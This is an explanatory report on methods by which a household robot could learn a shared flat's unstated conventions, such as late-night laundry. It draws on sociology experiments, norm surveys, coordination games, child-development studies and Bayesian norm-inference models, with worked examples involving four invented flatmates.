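The sociologist Harold Garfinkel found a way to reveal norms that nobody would think to mention. In an exercise he described in *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964), he asked students to view their family homes as a boarder would for fifteen minutes to an hour. One wrote that a short, stout man came in, kissed the student on the cheek and asked how school had been. The description was accurate but left out that the man was the student's father. A household robot's log could also record what people do accurately but leave out how they are related.

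Garfinkel then asked students to behave like boarders at home by being polite and formal, avoiding personal topics and speaking only when spoken to. Out of 49 students, five refused and four tried without success. Most of the other families were stunned. They demanded explanations, called the students rude or selfish, or decided that the students must be ill or overworked. One student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she minded if he had a snack, and she replied that he had been eating snacks there for years without asking. After hearing the explanation, one student's sister replied, "We're not rats, you know," and most families were still not amused, according to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*.

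Garfinkel's exercise can reveal norms that other methods can't. Few people would list "you needn't ask before opening the fridge" among the norms of their home, but the mother reacted as soon as her son asked if he could have a snack. A robot that asks permission for everything could break the same norm by accident.

The reactions are hard to interpret because the families mostly tried to explain what was wrong with the student and didn't say which norm the student had broken. The students had also changed several things at once, so nobody could tell whether the formal manners or the silence caused more offence. A robot would do better to change one thing at a time, but it would need a hypothesis about a norm before it could test for it.

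Livingston (2017), a sociology teacher who doesn't set norm-breaking exercises, finds that people react to breaches in a few predictable ways. Some ignore the breach, some look puzzled, some guess that it is a stunt, and a few ask what is going on. Livingston adds that deliberately breaking a norm is so hard that some students invent their results. A robot wouldn't find this hard, but the residents might treat its breach as a malfunction. If the robot starts a wash at eleven and Ines laughs, her laugh doesn't show how she would react if Dev did the same.

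Even a clear objection is limited evidence of a convention. It shows that Ines minds a late wash tonight, but not whether she would still mind if the other three had been washing late all month.

### Asking what people do, think and expect

Cristina Bicchieri's survey methods deal with that gap by asking about behaviour, belief and expectation separately. For the laundry, the questions to each resident might be:

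1. Do you avoid starting a wash after ten?
2. Do you think people here should avoid it?
3. How many of the other three avoid it?
4. How many of the other three think people should avoid it?
5. Would you still avoid it if the others started washing late, or if they stopped minding?

If all four avoid late washing but nobody thinks anyone should, the flat may have only a shared habit. If they all think people should avoid it but don't expect the others to agree, they share an opinion but don't yet have a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The third question measures empirical expectations, the fourth measures normative expectations, and the fifth asks whether compliance depends on either.

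People may give answers that make them look good. A partial remedy is a two-stage method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009, described by Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*. People first say what they consider appropriate, and then they, or a second group, guess the most common opinion from the first stage. Researchers can check the guesses against the first-stage answers and pay for correct ones, but they have no such check on the opinions themselves.

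### Paying people to match each other

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), combined the two stages into one. They described a situation to people, listed possible actions, and asked them to rate each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. This gave people a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion. The scale had no neutral option because people might have chosen the middle just to match each other.

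Their 199 participants rated actions in one of two versions of a game. In the first, one player has $10 and may give some to another player, who has nothing. In the second, each has $5, and the first player may give or take. The possible outcomes are identical, but the ratings weren't:

| Final split | Action in first version | Mean rating | Action in second version | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
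| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take or give nothing | 0.93 |

So the method can detect norms about how people reach an outcome, which is useful in a flat where Dev may have got the knife by asking for it or by taking it. But the averages can hide disagreement. Giving away all $10 had a mean rating of 0.18, which looks close to neutral, though 43 per cent of raters considered it very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate.

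Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict what a different group would do when playing for real money. In their model, the value of an action *a* to a person is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money it brings, V is how much the person values that money, N(a) is the action's mean rating, and γ is how much the person cares about doing what is appropriate. Across several experiments, people were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

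The method has held up fairly well. Huffman and colleagues repeated it with a sample of Americans and compared it with simpler methods, using 751 people in total. They got the same basic result, and only 3 of 22 average ratings differed significantly from the originals. However, almost half of the people using Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first, compared with less than a tenth of those who simply rated what was socially appropriate. The simple ratings also predicted the players' choices slightly better, and paying people made no significant difference. Huffman and colleagues warn that simple ratings may do worse where people disagree about a norm, because personal opinions then differ from social expectations.

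Having a stake in the outcome may affect people's reports of a norm less than one would expect. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected ratings from people deciding how much to give, people on the receiving end and uninvolved observers, and found the norms stable across the three groups. If that holds in homes, Dev, who likes to wash late, and Ines, who sleeps lightly, should give similar answers about what the flat considers appropriate.

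### The method in a flat of four

Suppose the robot asks the four residents to rate things someone might do at 11 p.m., and offers a small prize for matching the most common answer. The ratings below are invented.

| Action | Ines | Ruth | Tomas | Dev | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a wash | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −0.83 |
| Leave a pan to soak | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Leave a plate in the sink | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −0.50 |
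| Run the dishwasher | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.00 |

The flat seems to have norms about the first three actions, including a difference between pans and plates that a robot might easily miss. The mean for the dishwasher is zero because the residents disagree about it, not because they are indifferent, so the robot should ask before running it.

Krupka and Weber's formula then roughly predicts what Dev will do. Suppose washing his kit tonight is worth 3 to him, waiting until morning is worth 1, and the residents would rate waiting at 1. The total value is 3 − 0.83γ for washing and 1 + γ for waiting, so Dev waits if γ is above about 1.09.

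Playing the game with only four residents causes problems that a laboratory study doesn't have. If one resident changes an answer from very inappropriate to very appropriate, the mean moves by 0.5. With the 107 people who rated the first version of the game, it would move by about 0.02. The residents also know each other, so they can try to predict Ruth's answer in particular, and they may agree on their answers beforehand to win the prize.

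The ratings show what the residents consider appropriate, but not whether that depends on what other people do. To find out, the robot could ask them to rate a late wash under two descriptions, one in which nobody else has washed late this month and one in which everybody else has. Krupka and Weber report that Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton did something similar with a game about work, and found that people rated working hard as more appropriate when the other worker also worked hard. If the rating of a late wash rose from −0.83 to near zero, the robot would have evidence that the norm is conditional without waiting for the residents to change their habits.

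### When everyone is wrong about everyone else

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a situation in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others support it. In a hypothetical version of the flat, none of the four residents minds late washing and all would like to use the machine at eleven, but each believes that the other three would object. The robot asks each resident for their own opinion, then for a guess about the others' opinions, and then runs the matching game.

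| | Ines | Ruth | Tomas | Dev | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion of a late wash | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Guess at the others' usual opinion | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Answer in the matching game | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Everyone wins the prize in the matching game, so the result looks like the strongest possible norm. The machine's log is consistent with this, as it shows no late washes. A deliberate breach could also mislead the robot, because Tomas, who doesn't mind the noise, might frown at Dev for Ruth's sake. Only the question about private opinions reveals anything unusual.

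This flat has a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because expectations don't have to be true, but not in Southwood and Eriksson's, because none of the four residents accepts that they must avoid late washing. Either way, the residents will keep the machine off for now, but the robot should expect the arrangement to be fragile. One honest conversation could end it, whereas a norm that protected Ines's sleep would survive being discussed.

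The residents could have reached this position without anyone lying, if each avoids late washing out of politeness but assumes that the others avoid it because they disapprove. Nobody asks, because asking might look like a complaint. College roommates make a similar but smaller mistake. They tend to predict that a roommate would react to an intrusion with slightly more hostility than they would themselves. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found a much more serious case in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this belief, more of the men signed their wives up for a job-matching service.

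A robot could look for pluralistic ignorance by asking each resident in private, but it would struggle to keep the answers anonymous. If it announced that all four residents think late washing is fine, everyone would know everyone else's answer. If it announced that three do, the one who doesn't would know how the others answered. Residents who foresee this may say what they think the others want to hear, even when asked in private.

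### Surveys and norm lists for machines

Some researchers have collected norms so that designers can build them into devices. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) used vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical situations, to study what smart-home devices may reveal. Their theory, contextual integrity, describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the condition under which it is sent. For example, a sleep monitor might send its owner's sleeping habits to the owner's doctor if the owner has consented.

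The researchers combined lists of these elements and removed the nonsensical combinations, which left 3,840 flows. They had 1,731 American adults judge whether the flows were acceptable, which took less than six hours and cost $2,800. On average, people found it unacceptable for devices to send information outside the home unless the owner had agreed. They especially disliked advertising and indefinite storage. They also objected to devices sending information unrelated to their purpose. For example, a fitness tracker sending audio was much less acceptable than one sending exercise data.

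Changing one element at a time is a good way to find exceptions. Suppose the household robot knows that Dev came home at three in the morning. It may be fine to tell Ruth in an emergency but not when she is just curious, and not fine to tell Dev's mother in either case. The survey can't be used to check this because it covered only information about a device's owner. Apthorpe and colleagues left roommates and guests to later studies.

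Running the full survey in the flat would also be impractical. The information could be about any of the four residents and go to any of the other three, so with the original survey's nine types of information and only three conditions, the robot would have 4 × 3 × 9 × 3 = 324 questions to ask. It would have only four people to answer them, while the original researchers could spread their questions over more than a thousand.

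The psychologist Bertram Malle has worked on norms for robots more generally. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue that observation usually can't show how many people follow a norm, so designers should give a robot a starting estimate that it can update by watching and asking. To collect the initial norms, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. Each person saw four of eight places, which included a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do.

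The answers were highly specific to the place. Of the 80 most common prescriptions (ten for each place), 70 appeared for only one place. People produced fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed on them less. Only 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions appeared for only one place. In a second study, 100 people saw a picture of a place and a series of actions, and said whether each action was prescribed or prohibited there. They recognised the local prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions.

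This is a problem for the flat, because the arrangements about late washing, Ruth's knife and closed doors are all prohibitions. Ines would probably think of "wash your plate" long before "don't knock on a closed door". The robot may do better to show her candidate norms and ask which apply, since people recognised many norms they hadn't thought to write down. But someone has to come up with the candidates, and a list of norms from other kitchens won't include the one about Ruth's knife.

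Malle, Rosen and colleagues intend the lists only as a starting point. Their proposed robot stores how strongly people demand or forbid each action in each context, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then suggests plans in a simulation, and people from the community correct it when it has misjudged the context, missed a norm or got a norm's strength wrong. In the flat, if the robot proposed a wash at eleven, Ruth could tell it that this is fine when nobody else is home, and the robot could store that as a separate context.

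The result is still a table that pairs contexts with instructions, even though the definition of a norm behind it includes what people do and demand of one another. If the residents all started washing late, the robot would need new corrections unless it had also stored how the instruction depended on their behaviour. Reza Ghanadan, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the project, says in *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) that people continuously update their norms, which is one reason norms are difficult for machines.

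### What crowds of strangers can supply

Larger collections let an agent start with far more norms than any research team could gather for one home. For Social Chemistry 101 (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues had crowdworkers read short descriptions of everyday situations and write down the rules of thumb behind them. The collection has about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. An agent that knew this rule could make a good guess about running a washing machine at midnight, but it couldn't learn from the rule whether the owner lives alone.

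Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to include such circumstances in *NormBank*. They gave American crowdworkers a setting and a behaviour, and asked when that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The workers could specify people's roles, characteristics and other activities, as well as features of the surroundings such as the time of day. For example, a waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't do so while serving customers. The collection contains 155,423 norms for 70,215 situations.

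This design captures exceptions much better than a list of general rules. It records expectations less well, because the label "expected" covers both what people must do and what they will very probably do. Being in bed at midnight and keeping quiet at midnight could both be labeled "expected", but only keeping quiet is following a norm. An agent that learned from these labels could confuse the two kinds of expectation that Bicchieri's questions separate.

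The workers also didn't always agree. When other people checked a sample of the norms, a majority considered only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in background. One worker, who probably knew the custom, wrote that Cambodians normally honour their ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, while another marked this as unexpected. The first worker was right, so outvoting that worker would have made the collection worse.

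Households have the same problem on a smaller scale, and collecting more answers doesn't solve it. The more arbitrary an arrangement is, the less a newcomer can learn about it from other homes. Suppose that half of all households stop washing at nine in the evening and half at eleven. The average is ten, which is an hour too late for the first group and needlessly early for the second. An agent can still learn from the average that people want quiet at night, but it can learn little about the exact hour, which each home settled for itself.

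Suppose that in 70 flats out of 100 a shut door means "do not knock", and in the other 30 a sock on the handle means the same thing. An agent that relies only on the survey puts the probability of the door convention at 0.7 in every flat. In the coordination game from the previous section, reading doors is the better choice whenever that probability is above 0.4, so the agent reads doors everywhere and is wrong in all 30 flats that use socks. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because the agent already knows the correct average.

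The robot can still use the average as a first guess and then update it. Suppose it twice sees Ruth knock on Dev's shut door and Dev cheerfully let her in. If this would happen 10 per cent of the time in a flat that uses doors and 60 per cent in one that uses socks, each occasion divides the odds of the door convention by six. Two occasions reduce odds of 7 to 3 to about 0.065 to 1, which lowers the probability from 70 per cent to about 6 per cent.

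## How people pick up conventions and when they make exceptions

In the last example, the robot needed two knocks on Dev's door to change its mind about what a shut door means. Three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single action. In an experiment by Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, the children watched an adult do something without any sign, in words or manner, that it was the proper thing to do. They still inferred a norm and objected when somebody else broke it.

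An earlier experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested what leads children to infer a norm. The adults avoided phrases like "this is the way it goes", and the researchers varied whether the adult was teaching the child and whether the adult treated the action as familiar or seemed to be making it up on the spot. Three-year-olds inferred a norm without any teaching, as long as the adult treated the action as familiar. By that standard, a newcomer learns more from seeing Ines drop a pan in the sink without a glance than from hearing her wonder aloud where to put it.

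A child who learned this way would soon be right about the pans, but might also decide that coats belong on the third hook because Tomas used it yesterday. A robot fails the benchmark by Kim and colleagues if it treats a single observation as a habit, so the child would fail it too.

### Protesting when others get it wrong

Two-year-olds can't answer interview questions about norms, so researchers stage a mistake and see whether the child objects. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one task, an adult got a block into a gutter in two ways, by pushing it across a board with a bat and by tilting the board so that it slid in. In one condition, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as an accident. In the other, the adult presented both actions as equally good. A puppet then tilted the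 board.

Three-year-olds protested more when tilting was a mistake, often in normative terms such as "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds showed the same pattern only when the researchers also counted plain commands, such as "Take the stick!"

In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested if he had said he was going to play the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. So they pass the participation test, and they know that a game's rules don't bind someone who isn't playing. The exceptions test is harder because it also requires understanding what the arrangement is for.

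In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains such protests without assuming that children understand norms. Children may dislike it when a familiar sequence changes, and they may have learned that words like "No!" and "must" make other people change course. Max's announcement that he is going to dax doesn't rule this out, because it leads the child to expect daxing. Heyes suggests testing whether children still protest when the puppet's right and wrong actions are equally familiar. The same test would be useful for a household robot, because one that objected to every departure from routine could be mistaken for one that understood norms.

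It is also unclear whether young children know that a game could have had other rules. Rakoczy and colleagues note that young children tend to fail questions such as whether people could have called cows "horses", though the hypothetical wording may be the reason.

Children seem to know that a norm can depend on who agreed to it. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2016), 64 children aged about three and a half sat at a table with four puppets. One puppet proposed, for example, that a toy ladybird may sleep in one box but not in the other. Later, another puppet put the ladybird in the forbidden box. Each child saw four tasks like this, and the researchers counted how many led the child to protest in normative terms.

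| What the offending puppet had done earlier | Mean number of tasks with protest, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Agreed to the norm | 0.94 |
| Disagreed and proposed the opposite | 0.13 |
| Slept through the discussion | 0.19 |
| Declined to take part | 0.19 |

Even in the first condition, children protested in less than a quarter of the tasks, so a child's silence is poor evidence that no norm exists.

In a follow-up with 32 children, eight puppets and the child favoured one box, and a single puppet disagreed. The children then rarely protested, whoever broke the norm. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that for three-year-olds one dissenter prevents a norm from coming into force at all. That may be too strong, because children protested in an average of 0.44 tasks against a puppet that had agreed and in none against the dissenter, and an experiment with 16 children in each condition could easily miss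 a real difference. If the conclusion is right, children are much stricter about agreement than the flatmates are, since Tomas still has to keep the quiet hour even if Dev thinks it is silly.

### Copying actions that do nothing

*Over-imitation* means copying actions that neither the task nor any norm requires. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment. An adult does something useless to a container, such as tapping the lid, and then does something that gets a reward out. Most children copy both actions. If a puppet then skips the useless one, children often tell it that it made a mistake, which suggests that they see the useless action as part of how the task is done.

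Over-imitation increases with age. Speidel and colleagues (2021) point out that memory may explain part of the increase. A useless step makes the sequence longer, so younger children may leave it out because they have forgotten it.

Keupp and colleagues found in *Rational over-imitation* (2016) that preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying them meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with language models, which kept copying even when it was penalized.

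But in a study by Zhao (2023), children who understood the goal as building a tower copied the necessary actions even though this lost them rewards. When the goal was to collect marshmallows, they still stacked the materials first, as the adult had, but then found their own way to collect more. The two studies are compatible if children skip a disadvantageous step only when they think it is irrelevant to the goal. If Tomas rinses every plate three times, a robot that is running late could reasonably skip two of the rinses, unless it has reason to think they matter to someone.

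### Conventions, preferences and moral rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if it were done in another place. Judith Smetana asked preschoolers questions of this kind in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981). The children tended to say that hitting another child would be wrong even without a rule, but that leaving a toy in the wrong place was wrong only where there was a rule about it.

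A child who says that toys can go anywhere at a friend's house has passed the alternatives test for where toys are kept. This may be easier than the cow and horse case, where there were failures, because children have been to other houses, whereas few have had to imagine a language in which familiar words are swapped.

Children also enforce moral rules and conventions differently. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds protested against harm whoever caused it, but protested against breaches of a game's rules only when the offender belonged to their own group. If adults are similarly lenient with outsiders, a newly arrived robot could break the flat's conventions for weeks without anyone objecting, and it would learn more from how the residents respond to one another's breaches.

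Preschoolers can also tell a norm from a preference. *Sometimes, Even 3-Year-Olds Just Want to Fit In With the Group* (Neuroscience News) describes a Duke University study in which 104 children aged three and a half chose snacks and cups for a pretend tea party, then heard a teammate choose differently. Some teammates said they felt like using a certain snack that day, and others said people at Duke always used it. The children were more likely to change their choice when the teammate presented the alternative as a norm.

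In real homes, people can disagree about whether a norm exists. When Smetana interviewed teenagers and their parents about family conflicts, parents often treated matters such as an untidy bedroom as breaches of convention, while the teenagers thought their rooms were their own business. A robot that asked only the parents or only the teenagers would learn just one side's view of whether the home has a norm about tidy bedrooms.

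Adults sometimes extend a local standard to everyone. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about a woman who cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Many participants, especially poorer ones, thought this was wrong in other countries too, although nobody was hurt. It is debatable whether they over-generalised a convention, because they may have seen respect for the flag as a moral matter from the start.

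### How groups of adults settle on a convention

Simon Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty (1994) studied conventions with a game in which two people describe positions in a maze to each other. A player can point out a distinctive shape, trace a route, count rows or give coordinates. Some players changed partners within a small pool, so the pool built up a shared history. Others never played with anyone who shared that kind of history with them.

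Healey (1997) reports in *Expertise or Expert-ese?* that the players with a shared history quickly converged on one way of describing the maze without negotiating it. By then, they had met on average fewer than half of the others in the pool. Practice may lead everyone to the same best description, in which case the result would not be a convention.

Healey tested this with 48 students in groups of eight, who weren't told that there were groups. For five rounds they played only within their group. In the sixth round, half the pairs combined students from different groups. With practice, the average pair went from completing 2.4 descriptions in the first round to 8.1 in the last. But students in the mixed pairs went back to describing concrete shapes about as often as beginners did, while pairs from a single group used more abstract schemes. If practice alone had produced the abstract schemes,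 the mixed pairs would have used them just as much.

The mixed pairs were not measurably slower or less accurate than the others, so the students had dropped their group's way of talking when it stopped working. This is a good demonstration of conditionality, but the comparison involved only 12 pairs of each sort and could have missed a small difference in speed or accuracy.

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, used larger groups and a simpler task, the *naming game*. Two players saw the same picture of a face, each typed a name for it, and earned money if the names matched, then moved on to new partners. The players knew only what they and their partners had typed, and the largest groups had nearly a hundred people. A single name took over when partners were drawn at random from the whole group, but when people played only with their neighbours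 in a network, different names could survive in different parts of it.

A group can therefore arrive at a convention without a leader, a vote or any knowledge of what the whole group is doing. But the naming game leaves out most of what happens in a home. Players have no reason to prefer one name over another, and those who mismatch lose money but don't have to live with each other afterward.

### How a few people can overturn one

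In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) let 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30 settle on a name, then sent in accomplices who always used a different one. In each matched pair of groups, accomplices made up less than a quarter of one group and at least a quarter of the other.

In the five groups with the smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. A few others had tried it and gone back to the old one. In the five groups with the larger minorities, between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. Two matched groups differed by a single accomplice, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

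These results fit a simple model in which each player remembers the last several encounters and chooses whatever would have worked best in them. With a memory of 9 to 13 encounters, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of the players' choices. These people pass the change test, but by counting recent events, much like the robot with the 20-night memory. The experiment gave them no understandable reason for the change.

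Centola and colleagues warn that the threshold isn't always a quarter. It rises when people have longer memories, and real attachment to the old convention might raise it further. A household is also far smaller than any group they tested. One stubborn resident is a quarter of a household of four, but luck matters more than the threshold in such a small group.

Suppose Dev insists on socks while the other three use doors, and each resident goes along with the majority of the last 12 signals they have seen. A third of the signals that Ines sees come from Dev. The number of socks among her last 12 then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least 7 is

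P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(12−k), summed from k = 7 to 12, which is about 0.066.

If the three residents' memories are independent, there is about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.934³) that at least one of them has seen mostly socks. Suppose Ines has, and she keeps using socks for a while. Two thirds of the signals that Ruth and Tomas see are now socks, and the probability that socks make up the majority of a run of 12 rises to about 82 per cent. So Dev could convert the whole flat after one lucky fortnight, or wait for months without converting anyone. In a group of a thousand, such chance runs average out, and the tipping point becomes much sharper.

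### When people think it is fine to break a rule

Nearly everyone knows not to cut in line but can think of a case where it's acceptable. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge line-cutting in a range of situations. Participants' answers varied with the details, so they weren't applying "no cutting in line" as a fixed rule.

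One explanation is that people consider the rule's purpose. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2022) used a rule that participants would not have met before. A summer camp bans jumping into the pool with a big splash because the water ruins the children's artwork in a nearby tent. Anyone who knows this can see the ban matters less when the tent is empty. But purpose doesn't explain every exception. In one case, a girl jumps in to escape a bee, even though her splash does as much damage to the artwork as any other.

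Agreement explains the bee case better, since the young painters would presumably have let her jump if there had been time to ask. In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled*, Levine and colleagues (2024) call this kind of reasoning *virtual bargaining*. People consider whether those affected would agree to a breach if they could negotiate, and allow it if the answer is yes. The researchers found judgements that neither fixed rules nor a simple weighing of outcomes could explain. In the flat, while Ruth is out, Dev might take her knife without asking if it's needed to cut a bandage, because she would obviously agree, but not to open a tin of paint.

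People also ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine and colleagues described a lake where a new kind of fishing hook does no damage if a few people use it, but wipes out the fish if many do. Participants judged one man more harshly for using the hook when many others also wanted to, even though none of them used it.

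The flat's hot water has the same structure. Suppose the tank holds enough for two baths at seven in the morning, a hot bath is worth 1 to the person taking it, and a cold one is worth −2. Let U(k) be the total value when k people take a bath, with U(0) = 0, and let n be the number who would like one. Judging Dev's bath by its actual outcome means looking at U(1), which is 1 however many others are interested. Universalising means looking at U(n) instead:

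- If only Dev and Ines want a bath at seven, U(2) = 2, and Dev may go ahead.
- If all four want one, U(4) = 2 − 4 = −2, and Dev shouldn't help himself, even on a morning when the others stay in bed.

To make this judgement, a robot would have to know who had wanted to use the bathroom and held back, which records of who used it would not include.

Joseph Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to queues in *When It Is Not Out of Line to Get Out of Line*. They found that people's judgements about skipping the queue are explained partly by the actual outcome and partly by what would happen if everyone did the same. For example, a queue would still work if everyone who only wanted a napkin went straight to the counter, but there would be no queue if everyone in a hurry did.

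Adults therefore pass the exceptions test much more convincingly than three-year-olds have, but they also give a lot of weight to a rule's wording. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida (2020) gave people cases in which a rule's text conflicted with its purpose. Both affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule, but the text counted for more. Purpose had more influence when people answered spontaneously than when they had reason to think analytically.

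Unstated norms have no text, so people may apply them more flexibly than they applied the rules in that experiment. If so, a card on the washing machine could make the residents stricter about late washing than they were before Ines wrote it.

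## Simulated agents that infer norms from behaviour and reprimands

If nobody puts up a card, a robot has to work out the laundry arrangement from what the residents do and how they react. Since about 2010, computer scientists have written programs that do this in small simulated worlds. Most of the work in this section dates from before 2025, and its agents can do far less than today's language models. It is still useful because the researchers wrote their assumptions as equations, so readers can check whether an agent has learned a rule, a convention or something in between.

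### One late wash

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, had a learner compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. After every observation, the learner updates its odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the norm exists) / P(observation if it doesn't)

An observation includes what somebody did and whether anyone reprimanded them for it. Earlier programs mostly used one or the other. Some learned only from reprimands, while the simplest version of *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* assumed everybody complied.

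The laundry calculation near the start of this report works the same way. Ten early washes raised the probability of the norm from 10 to 76 per cent, or odds of 3.2 to 1. A late wash that drew a complaint then raised the probability further, but only because the robot assumed that residents almost never complain when no norm exists.

Suppose instead that Ines is sometimes short with people for other reasons. A late wash still has a probability of 0.02 with the norm and 0.3 without it, but it now draws a reprimand with probability 0.6 if the norm exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. If Dev washes late and Ines reprimands him, the odds become

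3.2 × (0.02 / 0.3) × (0.6 / 0.05) ≈ 2.6, or 72 per cent.

If nobody reacts, they become

3.2 × (0.02 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.95) ≈ 0.09, or about 8 per cent.

The breach is evidence against the norm, and the reprimand roughly offsets that evidence. Sanctions were a much clearer sign of a violation in Cranefield and colleagues' simulation, where a sanction was about 98 times as likely after a violation as after innocent behaviour. In this version of the flat, a reprimand is only 12 times as likely after a violation.

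The robot should also consider that the residents may just be tired by ten. Suppose it gives this explanation a 10 per cent chance too. Suppose it also assumes that tired people wash late 2 per cent of the time and reprimand each other no more often than people without a norm.

| | Norm | Tired by ten | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After ten early washes | 44% | 44% | 12% |
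| Then a late wash with a reprimand | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Or a late wash that nobody mentions | 8% | 18% | 74% |

However many early washes the robot sees, the norm can't rise above 50 per cent, because tiredness predicts them equally well.

People make similar inferences. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops some paper. Participants became less confident that there was a norm against doing so, then more confident again if an onlooker asked the person to correct it. A model with only norms predicted their judgements poorly, with correlations of 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. Models with both norms and personal desires reached at least 0.83. But a model with only desires reached 0.94 for the tray, so that scenario is weak evidence that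 people were also thinking about norms.

### Many norms at once

A real newcomer doesn't know which norm to test. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave a learner 68 candidate norms. The learner's world has apples to eat, a river that slows the apples' growth when it gets dirty, patches of territory, and agents with different roles, such as farmer and cleaner.

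In this model, a norm is a function that takes the record of what an agent has done and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it hasn't. Norms come in two forms:

- A *prohibition* consists of a set of actions and an effect that they must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that has apples and lies in somebody else's territory.
- An *obligation* consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

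In the flat, "no washing after ten" is a prohibition, while "whoever finishes the milk buys more by the following evening" would be an obligation.

The learner assumes that everyone in the group has the same norms. Before it observes anything, it gives each candidate norm a probability that everyone complies with it nearly all the time. Because norms apply to the whole group, unlike individual desires, the learner can combine evidence from everyone it watches. If Ines, Ruth and Tomas all avoid late washing, that is evidence that Dev should avoid it too.

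To update its belief in a norm, the learner first works out how valuable each action would be to another agent if the norm existed, including the cost of breaking it. It then assumes that agents usually choose the better actions but sometimes make mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(Q)

where Q is the action's value, including what it leads to later. Finally, the learner multiplies its belief by the probability of what the agent actually did and rescales.

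Tomas and his muddy kit show why this is useful. Suppose that using the machine at eleven is worth 2 to him and leaving the kit in a bucket is worth 1. Without a norm, he would choose the bucket with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27. If a norm lowers the value of late washing by 3, to −1, that probability rises to e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88. Seeing him use the bucket once therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3, as much as seeing three or four early washes, because he gave something up by using the bucket.

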